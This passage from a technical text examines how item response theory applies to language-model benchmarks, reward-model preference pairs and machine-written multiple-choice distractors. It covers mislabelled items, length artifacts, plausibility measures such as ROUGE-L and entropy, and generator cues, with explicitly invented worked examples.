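The researchers fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the zero ceiling explained the answers better. They flagged 874 items, 5% of those fitted. To check these, they had GPT-5.4 read the arguments of models on both sides. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding matters of taste, 95% were mislabelled.

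The hard chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, had the highest share of flagged items, at 32%. In that section, the rejected response is a good, detailed answer with factual errors added, while the chosen response is deliberately short. The detail missing from the chosen response can matter more than the error in the rejected one, so whether the label is wrong depends on how serious the error is and how much detail the user needed.

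Some flagged items have a correct key. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked, and Land and Bikel treated its keys as correct. Their method still flagged six of the 165 questions. On those six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models agreed on the same plausible distractor. The models' answers alone aren't enough to tell this apart from a wrong key, so Land and Bikel recommend using the flags only to decide which items a person should review.

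### Why a reward margin is not a difficulty

The Rasch and Bradley–Terry formulas look alike:

Rasch: P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Bradley–Terry: P(chosen response wins) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

The Rasch model uses the difference between a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two responses' scores. The resemblance between the models therefore doesn't justify reading a reward margin as a measure of how easy a pair is.

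The two models do have a mathematical connection, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace to work by David Andrich in 1978. Take a test-taker who got exactly one of two items right. Under the Rasch model, the odds that it was item 1 and not item 2 are

exp(θ − b₁) / exp(θ − b₂) = exp(b₂ − b₁)

In the Rasch model, if a test-taker answers exactly one of two items correctly, it is more likely to be the easier one, and the probability does not depend on the test-taker's ability. This comparison has the form of a Bradley–Terry model, and *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) uses such comparisons to estimate item difficulties. They compare whole items and require answers from many test-takers, whereas a reward model compares two responses to the same item.

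Suppose a reward model gives a pair a margin of 1.5. If we read this as ability minus difficulty, the ability could be 1.5 and the difficulty 0, or they could be 3 and 1.5. Comparing several pairs scored by the same reward model removes the unknown ability. Its margins would then rank the pairs by difficulty, but only if the pairs that are easy for this model are also easy for others, which we can't tell from one model's scores. A large margin may come from a length difference that doesn't affect other reward models' scores. The scale is also arbitrary, since doubling all of a reward model's scores doubles its margins without changing which answer it scores higher in any pair.

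Difficulty therefore describes how a stated population of models handles a pair, while a margin covers only one model. Even a difficulty estimated from many models may not apply to people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared how people and language models rated 1,600 news summaries. They fitted a Rasch-type model to each group, allowing for strict and lenient raters, and measured how far the ratings differed from the fitted model's predictions. For three expert raters and the seven larger language models, estimates of the summaries' quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation for how far ratings differed from predictions was only 0.09. People and language models thus largely agreed on which summaries were good, but not on which were hard to rate consistently.

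Discrimination calculated from models' answers is also a poor guide to discrimination among students. Among reading questions for the same language level, *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.23 between the two.

### When the total score measures the wrong ability

Like the classical statistics, item response theory can miss a cue that runs through a whole test, because it also judges the items by an ability derived from them. If most of the items share the cue but some don't, the sound items can even look faulty. The argument has four premises:

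1. The discrimination of a pair measures how well success on it matches success on the whole set.
2. In most of the pairs, the same artifact points to the chosen response.
3. A judge can get these pairs right by following the artifact, without knowing the answer.
4. The judges that follow the artifact are not the ones that know the most, and following it is worth more points on this set than knowing more.

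If all four hold, the total score ranks judges mainly by whether they follow the artifact. Results on pairs with the artifact then agree with the total score, so those pairs appear to discriminate well, while clean pairs appear to discriminate badly.

Suppose six reward models judge 20 pairs of responses. In 16 pairs the chosen response is longer, and in the other four the responses have the same length. Models A, B and C pick the longer response and guess when the lengths are equal. Models D, E and F ignore length, identify the correct response in about half the pairs, and guess on the rest. The last column shows each model's score on 20 other pairs that people have checked. In those pairs, the two responses have equal lengths, and the rejected one contains errors that a model made while attempting a correct answer.

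| Reward model | 16 pairs with the length cue | 4 clean pairs | Total out of 20 | Checked natural errors, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 17 | 11 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 12 | 3 | 15 | 16 |
| F | 11 | 3 | 14 | 14 |

*Item Discrimination Indices*, a note on the classical statistics, describes a simple measure of discrimination, the success rate of the high scorers minus that of the low scorers. A, B and C have the three highest total scores. They got 98% of the pairs with the cue right, compared with 73% for D, E and F, so these pairs have an average discrimination of +0.25. On the clean pairs, A, B and C got 42% right and D, E and F got 75%, which gives −0.33. Removing the pairs with negative discrimination would therefore remove mostly clean ones, and the remaining set would reward length even more. Leaving each pair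 out of the total scores used to judge it doesn't help here, because A, B and C still score highest.

More advanced statistical models don't solve the problem. In the two-parameter model, each correct answer counts towards ability in proportion to the item's discrimination, so the pairs with the length cue would get extra weight. Geoff Masters gave this warning about educational tests in *Item discrimination* (1988). His 1987 note, *Undesirable Item Discrimination*, describes a test of German taken by German and Dutch students. The analyst deleted one item that discriminated unusually well. It used a conversation about German politics, which the German students knew more about for reasons unrelated to their command of the language. That item stood out because the rest of the test was sound. If most items had shared the flaw, the sound ones would have looked unusual instead.

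The fourth premise is the most likely to fail. If every judge followed the length cue equally, they would all get the pairs with that cue right, and only the clean pairs would separate them. If the most knowledgeable judges also followed the cue most closely, total scores would still rank judges by knowledge but would exaggerate the gaps between them. The same pairs can therefore seem to discriminate very well with one panel of judges and not at all with another.

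Common uses of discrimination can make the problem worse. Fei and colleagues ranked models with 41 questions, chosen because they gave the most information about ability, and got close to the ranking from all 31,554. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, chose texts for human evaluation by multiplying difficulty by discrimination. This worked slightly better than choosing the texts on which automatic scores varied most, but less well than choosing those for which the models' outputs differed most. Any method that selects for discrimination would favour pairs with the length cue if applied to the 20 pairs above. To set their ability scale, Land and Bikel used only items whose results correlated above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same benchmark section. That makes sense if most of the section is sound, but in a section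 like the one in the table it would exclude the clean pairs. Estimating one ability for each model across 32 sections gives them some protection, because the sections include mathematics questions that are unlikely to share a cue with the chat pairs.

### Checking against an outside criterion

The obvious remedy is to measure ability on something else. Ranking the models by the last column of the table puts D, E and F in the top half, and both results change sign. Discrimination is now −0.25 for pairs with the length cue and +0.33 for clean pairs. This change comes entirely from the new standard for a strong judge, since the reward models' answers to the 20 pairs are the same as before.

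The remedy works only if the outside set is free of the artifact. Models' natural errors have surface features of their own. If a weak model wrote the wrong answers and a strong one wrote the right answers, a judge could do well by recognising clumsy writing. Matching the lengths, as in the example, removes only one cue. People or programs should also check the labels, rather than a panel of language models, which may share the bias that the outside set is supposed to reveal. Land and Bikel's checking model, GPT-5.4, was itself one of their 114 test-takers. Removing its answers barely changed their ranking of suspicious items, but that can't rule out a bias shared by all the models.

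The outside set also has to be fairly large. With 20 pairs, the measured difference in accuracy between a judge that is right 75% of the time and one that guesses has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so chance could easily hide it. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points.

Fei and colleagues' results show why such a check is useful even when a statistical model fits well. They compared their ability estimates for 48 models with ratings from Arena.ai, a website where people vote on which of two responses is better. Bock's original model was better than the two-parameter model at predicting which option a language model would choose, with 67% accuracy against 64%. Yet its ranking of the models was no closer to the Arena ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the two-parameter model and 0.87 for plain accuracy. These differences are within the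 margin of error. The extended version of Bock's model reached 0.92. Arena voters may also reward style, so the ratings are not a pure measure of knowledge.

### Estimating the cue instead

Another approach is to keep the flawed items and estimate how much each model gains from the cue. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, published in November, did this with 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Under the Rasch and two-parameter models, a stronger model has a better chance on every item. Luo and colleagues relaxed this by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map and adding their distance to the formula:

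log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness − distance between model and item

On the map, a model does better on nearby items than its overall ability would suggest. Items close together often had the same correct answer. In Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the opposite. Their totals were almost the same, but neither total is much evidence of how well the model reasons.

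The researchers then added a term for how much better or worse each model did when a particular answer was correct. Removing the term's estimated contribution moved two models with almost equal totals, 3,253 and 3,239, in opposite directions. One dropped from 396th to 814th place, and the other rose from 344th to 97th. The median change across all models was 61 places. The term isn't purely a measure of bias towards certain answers, because questions whose answer is "Yes" may also differ in content from those whose answer is "No".

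Luo and colleagues also tested the correction against a second measurement. They asked 17 models the same questions in two ways, scoring either the letter of an option or its full text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Correcting the letter-based ranking for the models' preferences for particular letters lowered the correlation to 0.88. They don't regard the text-based ranking as the true one, but the result suggests that subtracting an estimated bias can't replace an outside criterion.

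The map could also be useful for preference data. If pairs clustered by the generator that wrote the rejected response rather than by subject, that would suggest the judges differ in how they respond to the generators' habits.

### Rubric criteria as items

Item response theory can also treat responses as the test-takers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models each response's quality in place of a test-taker's ability, and treats differently worded versions of the judging prompt as items. Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts aren't comparable. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) puts the scores on one scale by treating documents as test-takers and a shared list of criteria as items.

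In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (September 2026), Yazdani, Souri and colleagues used the idea to train language models. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, such as naming thiamine or advising the patient to see a doctor. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the usual reward adds up the points for those met. Yazdani and colleagues instead treat each criterion as a test item. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and the reward is the level of quality that best explains which criteria the response met and missed.

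The researchers replaced the sigmoid with a similar curve, the cumulative normal distribution. With the sigmoid, responses are ranked only by the total discrimination of the criteria they meet, so meeting a hard criterion counts no more than meeting an easy one that discriminates equally well. With the normal curve, difficulty also affects the ranking. When the researchers gave all criteria the same discrimination, the normal curve separated 83% of the pairs of medical responses that met equal numbers of criteria, while the sigmoid separated none.

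After training with this reward, the language model Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of criteria on average across four datasets, compared with 73.4% with the usual reward. The new reward changed the results of two other models by only −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the 1.7-point gain may be due to chance. On two benchmarks with other rubrics, the gain was 0.1 to 0.7 points.

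The method was more clearly useful for reducing the judge's work. The researchers used the estimated parameters to pick the most informative half of the criteria and had the judge check only those. The trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained with the usual reward and all the criteria. The benefit came more from difficulty than from discrimination. On two of the four datasets, choosing criteria by discrimination alone saved no more judging than choosing them at random.

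Contamination of the total is a risk here too, because this method treats whatever the criteria have in common as quality. If long responses met more criteria of every sort, the estimated quality would partly measure length. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the new reward led to shorter responses than the usual reward on every dataset.

### Few test-takers, and related ones

Bock's model needs a lot of data. *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* calls for at least 7,220 students for a test with 361 options, or ten students for each of the 722 parameters (a slope and an intercept per option). Nobody has that many different reward models. Fei and colleagues got useful estimates with far fewer test-takers, partly because they recorded the probability a language model gave to every option and not just its final choice. Reward models also give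 each response a score, but the scores have no common scale.

Land and Bikel repeated their search for wrong labels with smaller panels. The table below shows how many of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, leaving out matters of taste. The last column is for a simpler method, which counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the label.

| Models in the panel | Item response theory | Counting disagreements |
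|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models, the advantage of item response theory over the simple count had almost disappeared, and with seven, the simple count did better. A team with only a few reward models may gain little from fitting item response curves.

A panel of models can also provide less information than its size suggests. Item response theory assumes that, once ability is accounted for, a test-taker's answers are independent of one another and of other test-takers' answers. Language models break this assumption because many share training data or descend from the same base model. If the errors of 20 models have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as precise as that of three independent models. Land and Bikel excluded models whose results correlated at 0.8 or more with those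 of another model in the panel, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78, and they acknowledge that they have fewer than 114 independent test-takers.

Items can also be related. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) warn in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that the independence assumption fails when items paraphrase each other or can be solved with the same narrow trick. RM-Bench, for example, includes nine variants of a pair about how to beat one's wife at checkers. The assumption also fails when pairs share an artifact, because a judge that uses it on one pair will probably use it on the others.

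Researchers can look for this by testing whether answers to different items are still correlated after controlling for ability. Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria, and that most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording. The test can detect an artifact shared by a few pairs. It is much less useful when most pairs share the artifact, because estimated ability then largely measures the tendency to follow it. Controlling for ability then removes the correlation among the flawed pairs, and any correlation that remains is among the clean ones.

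## Measuring plausibility without human test-takers

Exam boards test new questions on people first, but a trial can take hundreds or thousands of participants, so a developer with 200,000 machine-written wrong answers (distractors) can't try them all on students. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate plausibility by computer. Some compare a new distractor with one that a person wrote. Others ask a language model for a rating or a prediction, or look at how a model spreads its probability over the options. Each method measures something different, and each gives high scores to some bad distractors.

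### Word overlap with human distractors

The cheapest check compares a machine-written distractor with those that people wrote for the same question, using formulas from other fields. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the new text's words and short phrases occur in the reference text. ROUGE, from automatic summarisation, measures how many of the reference's words and phrases occur in the new text. A variant called ROUGE-L, which the survey *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (2024) describes, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. In its simplest form, the score is

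ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared series / (words in the new text + words in the reference)

Suppose a teacher's distractor is "A deficiency of riboflavin causes beriberi" (riboflavin is another B vitamin), and a model writes "Beriberi results from a lack of niacin", which is about as good. The longest series of words the two share in order is "a" followed by "of", so the model's answer scores 4/13, or 0.31. Both "A deficiency of granite causes beriberi" and the correct answer, "A deficiency of thiamine causes beriberi", share five words in order with the teacher's distractor and score 10/12, or 0.83.

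*BERT-based distractor generation for Swedish reading comprehension questions using a small-scale dataset* (2021) warns that comparing distractors with a reference can give low scores to valid ones that differ from it and high scores to ungrammatical ones that resemble it. The low scores are hard to avoid, because the few distractors a teacher writes can't cover all the good ones. *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests* (2023) makes this point and instead measures incorrectness, plausibility and diversity separately. *DISTO* (2023) trains a model to score distractors, using deliberately poor ones as negative examples. A model trained this way may only learn to recognise the method that produced the poor ones.

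### Ratings by a language model

A language model can rate a distractor without a human-written reference. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026), which predicts the difficulty of mathematics questions, has Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each wrong option from 1 to 5. A 1 means the option is nonsensical or unrelated, a 3 means it might come from a common slip, and a 5 means students would find it highly tempting. The model first reasons about why a student might choose each option, and the researchers combine the ratings from three runs.

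These ratings don't test whether the answer key is correct. The prompt gives the correct answer and labels every other option incorrect, so a model that follows it will treat "vitamin B1" as a mistake, and probably a very tempting one.

The model may also judge a distractor as if it were meant to be a good answer. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o grade distractors for 700 questions and other tasks. It gave 123 of them a score of 1 or 2, and in 32 of those cases it took marks off because the distractor was wrong, even though it was instructed to give wrong answers higher scores. Byun and Choi went back to human raters.

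A model that rates each answer separately can also be overconfident. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) asked the language model Qwen3-8B about ten possible answers to each trivia question, one at a time, and added up its confidence in them, allowing for answers that meant the same thing. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 1, but it was often higher, especially on questions the model had got wrong. They suggest that when a model knows little about a subject, merely seeing a claim makes it more confident in the claim. They correct for this by dividing each confidence by the total, so a rating for one answer is hard to interpret without ratings for the others.

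Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, tested GPT-4o's judgments of distractors against real students' choices. When GPT-4o scored distractors against a list of criteria, it identified which of two distractors more students chose 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It reached 64% when it reasoned about what students might misunderstand and then compared the two directly.

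### Predicting what students will choose

The benchmark *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tests whether a model can predict which wrong answer to a mathematics question students choose most often and which they choose least often. Lee and colleagues trained a model specifically to compare distractors in this way. Their data came from a South Korean online learning platform, which records how often students pick each distractor in questions on Python, databases and machine learning. Their ranker, a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, takes a question, the correct answer and two distractors. It explains why each distractor might mislead a student, then predicts which one more students would choose. It was right 67.5% of the time on questions it hadn't seen. On a sample of 60 pairs, it scored 70% and two professors of data science scored 71.7%.

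The ranker must choose one of two distractors even when both are implausible. Given granite and cotton as possible causes of beriberi, for example, it would still have to rank one as more tempting. The method may also need new data for each subject. An earlier ranker design that had worked well on mathematics questions did no better than chance on the computing questions, scoring 48.8% after retraining on Lee and colleagues' data.

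Lee and colleagues then used the ranker to sort distractors into better and worse, and trained a distractor generator on the resulting pairs with DPO. They tested it with 40 questions and 15 university students. Every question had one distractor each from the finished generator, the generator before DPO, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o.

| Generator | Picks by the stronger half of students | Picks by the weaker half | Total picks | Discrimination index |
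|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38 | 44 | 82 | 0.162 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 23 | 45 | 0.119 |
| Before DPO | 32 | 42 | 74 | 0.194 |
| After DPO | 39 | 47 | 86 | 0.212 |

Students picked the finished generator's distractors most often, but only four more times than GPT-3.5's, a difference that could easily be chance with 15 students. The discrimination figures are hard to interpret because distractors from all four generators appeared in the same questions.

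The students' choices also don't fit well with the ranker's predictions. On Python questions, the ranker preferred the finished generator's distractors to GPT-3.5's in 59% of comparisons and to GPT-4o's in 54%, so GPT-4o came closer to matching the generator. But on the 20 Python questions the students answered, they picked the finished generator's distractors 45 times, GPT-3.5's 42 times and GPT-4o's only 14 times. One possible reason is that the ranker learned from explanations written by GPT-4o.

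### Entropy over the options

Another approach is to have a language model answer the question and record the probability it gives to each option. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads that probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With four options, the entropy of the model's answer probabilities ranges from 0 bits, when the model gives one option 100%, to 2 bits, when it gives each option 25%. Distractors that draw probability away from the correct answer should raise the entropy.

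Byun and Choi replaced the distractors in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with ones from D-GEN, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned to write distractors. They then measured the entropy of three other large models on both versions. Each model's average entropy changed by at most 0.03 bits in each of four subject areas, and only one of these twelve changes was statistically significant. 21 language models also ranked in almost the same order on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.99, although their accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on average on the new one.

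The comparison works because the models and questions are the same in both versions. A single entropy value is much harder to interpret. On the original MMLU questions, average entropy was between 0.51 and 0.57 bits for Qwen2.5-72B and between 1.06 and 1.09 bits for Mixtral. By this measure, the same distractors would be about twice as plausible to Mixtral as to Qwen2.5-72B. The method also needs a set of good human distractors, and developers often generate distractors because they don't have such a set.

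Entropy also rises when two options are correct. D-GEN sometimes wrote distractors that were also correct for common-sense questions, where human raters gave its distractors an average of 3.76 out of 5 for being clearly wrong, compared with 5.00 in mathematics. One question asks for a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The keyed answer is "She made up an excuse", but the distractor "She got in trouble" also fits, so a model could reasonably split its probability between them.

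### Normalized residual entropy

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, published in August, try to separate competition among the distractors from the model's confidence in its answer. They leave out the option the model considers most likely, rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divide the entropy of these by its highest possible value:

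H_norm = −Σ p′ᵢ log₂ p′ᵢ / log₂(k − 1)

Here k is the number of options, p′ᵢ is a rescaled probability, and the sum runs over the remaining options. A value of 1 means those options share the remaining probability evenly, and a value near 0 means one of them has nearly all of it. This resembles Raymond and colleagues' adjusted threshold for exams, which is based only on the people who got the question wrong.

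The formula ignores how much probability was left to share, so Song and Park report the probability of the top option alongside the score. The score also depends heavily on the model. Its average on the same 1,000 CommonsenseQA questions was 0.754 for Gemma-2 9B, 0.390 for Llama-3 8B and 0.320 for Qwen-2.5 7B, even though Gemma and Qwen had almost the same accuracy (85.3% and 86.5%).

### Scoring the beriberi options

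The table below applies four of these measures to three sets of wrong options. Each option is a full sentence of the form "A deficiency of niacin causes beriberi". Word overlap is the average ROUGE-L score against the teacher's sentence about riboflavin. The ratings and probabilities are invented. The ratings are 4, 3 and 2 for the first set, 5, 3 and 2 for the second, and 1 for every option in the third.

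| Wrong options | Model's probabilities, thiamine first | Word overlap | Mean rating (1–5) | Entropy (0–2 bits) | Normalized residual entropy (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niacin, vitamin C, vitamin K | 70%, 25%, 4%, 1% | 0.79 | 3.0 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Vitamin B1, vitamin C, vitamin K | 50%, 48%, 1%, 1% | 0.77 | 3.3 | 1.14 | 0.18 |
| Granite, cotton, petrol | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

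A teacher would choose the first set, but it doesn't come first on any of the measures. Granite, cotton and petrol have the highest word overlap because they are single words, like riboflavin, and the highest normalized residual entropy because the model gives them equally low probabilities. The second set has the highest rating and the highest entropy because it contains another correct answer. If someone who knows the subject removed the second set, the rating and the entropy would both correctly rank the first set above granite, cotton and petrol.

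### Plausible to whom?

Entropy measures the uncertainty of the model that supplied the probabilities, and people may be tempted by other options. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 language models with human test-takers on 1,053 questions in reading, US history and economics. They presented each question with its options in four orders and averaged the probabilities. The larger models were far more confident than people, so the researchers evened out each model's probabilities by the amount that best matched them to the human answers. They made this adjustment on the same questions they used for the comparison, so the results are a best case for the models.

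They compared the models with a baseline that gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest evenly among the wrong ones. For the earlier class of 20 students, half of whom chose thiamine and none vitamin K, it might give each distractor 17%. A model could do better just by giving vitamin K a lower probability than the other two distractors. Yet only a few of the largest models clearly beat the baseline, and only on one set of reading questions for intermediate learners of English. Large models were good at finding the correct answer but poor at predicting which wrong answers people choose.

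Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, found more agreement between models and students. They used 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. When a language model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most popular wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing among the three distractors would give 33%. The two results are compatible, because a model can often pick the most popular distractor and still be wrong about how students divide among all three. Liu and colleagues' figure also covers only the questions a model gets wrong, and better models get fewer wrong.

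Role-play can help a model predict how hard a question is. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had language models answer 631 US mathematics questions in the role of pupils at four skill levels. The share of simulated pupils who answered correctly correlated with the real share at up to 0.82. This measures only how many pupils get a question right, so it doesn't show that the simulated pupils chose the same wrong answers as the real ones.

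How often a term appears in text isn't a good guide to its appeal either. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, estimated how prevalent each option was in Wikipedia and asked 106 people which option most of the public would recognise. Where they found a clear relationship between the two, it was negative. The prevalence of the correct answer relative to its distractors predicted how many students got the question right only when the search included the question, and then only very weakly.

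### Machine-written distractors resemble one another

Zotos and colleagues also had five language models write new distractors for questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science, and counted how many were identical. The models' distractors matched one another more than they matched the human-written ones. The distractors from the three Qwen models had the most in common.

This doesn't make the machine-written distractors worse, since a model may produce good ones that the human authors missed. But it does mean that five models aren't five independent sources of wrong answers. If they all answer the beriberi question with "niacin", mixing their output won't prevent the word from becoming a sign of a rejected response.

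Models agree much less about how strongly existing distractors compete. Song and Park ranked questions by normalized residual entropy for each of six models and compared the rankings. The average correlation over all 15 pairs was between −0.01 and 0.09, depending on the benchmark, so one model's value for a question barely predicts another's. A likely reason is that the models leave very little probability to divide among the other options. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma and Qwen gave their top option 98% and 99% on average, so the measure mostly describes how they split the remaining 2% or 1%. Song and Park use the measure only to compare whole benchmarks and advise against judging single questions by it.

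### When a model grades a model's distractors

If language models tend to produce the same distractors, they may also tend to rate them highly, which is a problem for developers who have one model write distractors and another check them. SciCustom, for example, builds science benchmarks to order by having a language model write distractors for existing questions and answers, turning them into multiple-choice items. In *SciCustom*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 500 of these items from 1 to 10. The average was 8.7 for transparency, where a high score means that superficial wording doesn't reveal which options are distractors, and 7.9 for scientific plausibility.

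Gu and colleagues call Claude an independent judge, but they don't name the model that wrote the distractors. Even a judge from another company may share that model's tendencies. Claude's ratings would be better evidence if they had also tested whether it could tell distractors whose popularity with students they knew from deliberately bad ones.

Even a single model favors somewhat different answers when writing than when grading. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B produce ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The answer it was most likely to write was also the one it was most confident in when checking them on 592 questions. This is well above the roughly 100 matches expected from picking at random, but a grader could still reject the answer a writer prefers.

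Gu and colleagues' other check is more informative because it doesn't rely on Claude's judgment of the distractors. They gave Claude the options and a simplified question without the scientific context, and it picked the key 22% of the time. Guessing would give 20% to 25% with four or five options. This partial-input test suggests that the options didn't reveal the key to Claude, but it can't show that the distractors are wrong. If thiamine and vitamin B1 were both options, Claude would have trouble telling which one was the key, and its accuracy would fall. A reward model trained on thousands of such items might also learn cues that Claude, which hadn't trained on them, didn't use.

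Three master's students reviewed a separate sample of 50 chemistry questions. They marked a question as faulty if it contained a scientific error, if the answer key was wrong, or if another option was clearly better. The average correctness score was 0.92, so they found fault with about one question in twelve. Claude's average ratings don't show which ones.

### What a plausibility score has to state

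A plausibility score means little unless the developer specifies who would be tempted by the wrong answer. For a school exam, that group is the students who don't know the answer, and none of the models in these studies is a reliable substitute for them. For preference data, it is the models that will be trained on the pairs. A model's own probabilities may then be the right measure, even if the wrong answer wouldn't fool a person. The developer still has to specify which model, because the results may not carry over to another.

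Reports of a plausibility score also have to state the task the model performed. Liu and colleagues found that models' probabilities correlated with students' choices among the distractors at 0.28 to 0.37 when the models saw all the options and chose a letter, but at 0.13 to 0.18 when they scored the text of each answer by itself. Ordinary reward models score each answer by itself, so entropy over a list of letters measures performance on a task they don't do.

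Finally, someone has to check that each distractor is wrong, especially those with the highest scores, because a second correct answer is very attractive to anyone who knows the subject. Even distractors chosen to be irrelevant can be right. Song and Park replaced all the distractors in their benchmarks with names of cities, expecting the models to answer almost every question correctly. They examined 30 questions that models still got wrong, and in six of them a city was a plausible answer. In one question, about where some people went to try blowfish, the key was "fish market" and the cities included Tokyo.

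A complete claim about the beriberi question might read: "Of 50 first-year nursing students who missed this four-option question, 30 chose niacin, and a nutritionist confirmed that a lack of niacin does not cause beriberi."

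## How a wrong answer reveals its origin

A wrong answer can tempt people who don't know the subject and still contain traces of the machine that wrote it. A feature of a response is a generator artifact if it meets two conditions:

1. On the same prompts, the feature is more common in one generator's responses than in another's.
2. Adding or removing the feature would not make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

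Counting can settle the first condition, but the second requires judgement. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automatic search for surface cues in text data. In film reviews, the search found words such as "terrible" and "superb", which predict whether a review is negative or positive. These words aren't artifacts, because they express the opinion that a review classifier is meant to detect. Length is harder to judge, because an extra sentence may be padding or an explanation the user needs.

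Saying that a dataset "has an artifact" can mean that chosen and rejected responses differ in how often they contain some cue, that a classifier can use the cue to tell them apart in new pairs, or that a particular model relies on the cue, so that editing it out would change the model's decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if chosen responses end with a full stop more often than rejected ones, a classifier that strips punctuation still can't detect the difference, and a reward model that could detect it may rely on something else. Developers can test the first two claims before they train a reward model.

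### How much a single cue gives away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well one feature predicts which response is the chosen one. They assume that one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, independently of each other. A judge picks the response that has the feature, and guesses if both have it or neither does. If the feature appears in a share p_c of chosen responses and a share p_r of rejected ones, the judge's accuracy is

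accuracy = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the judge picks the response without it. In the earlier example, 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones ended with a full stop. Only the chosen response has a full stop in 63% of pairs, and the judge gets these right. It guesses on another 34% and gets half of them right, so it is right on 80% of pairs overall.

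Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't narrow the gap between p_c and p_r, because the gap comes from differences in how the two models write. An average over the whole dataset can also hide a gap. Suppose headings appear in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses to mathematics questions, and the reverse holds for an equal number of programming questions. Headings then appear in half of the chosen and half of the rejected responses overall, so the formula gives 50%. But a judge that can tell mathematics from programming can use headings to pick the chosen response 80% of the time.

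Drawing responses from many models weakens such cues, because each model's habits will appear in both chosen and rejected responses. It doesn't remove cues that correlate with quality across models. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, the chosen responses will still be longer on average.

Curci and colleagues had several pairs of models answer the prompts of an existing preference dataset, with the larger model in each pair writing the chosen response. In the original dataset, the responses came from many models and a language model judged them. The table below compares response lengths.

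| Writer of chosen responses | Writer of rejected responses | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | Many models | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B also generated the Olmo 3 pairs. On the prompts Curci and colleagues used, a judge that always picked the longer response would match the label about 80% of the time.

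### Early cases in language tests

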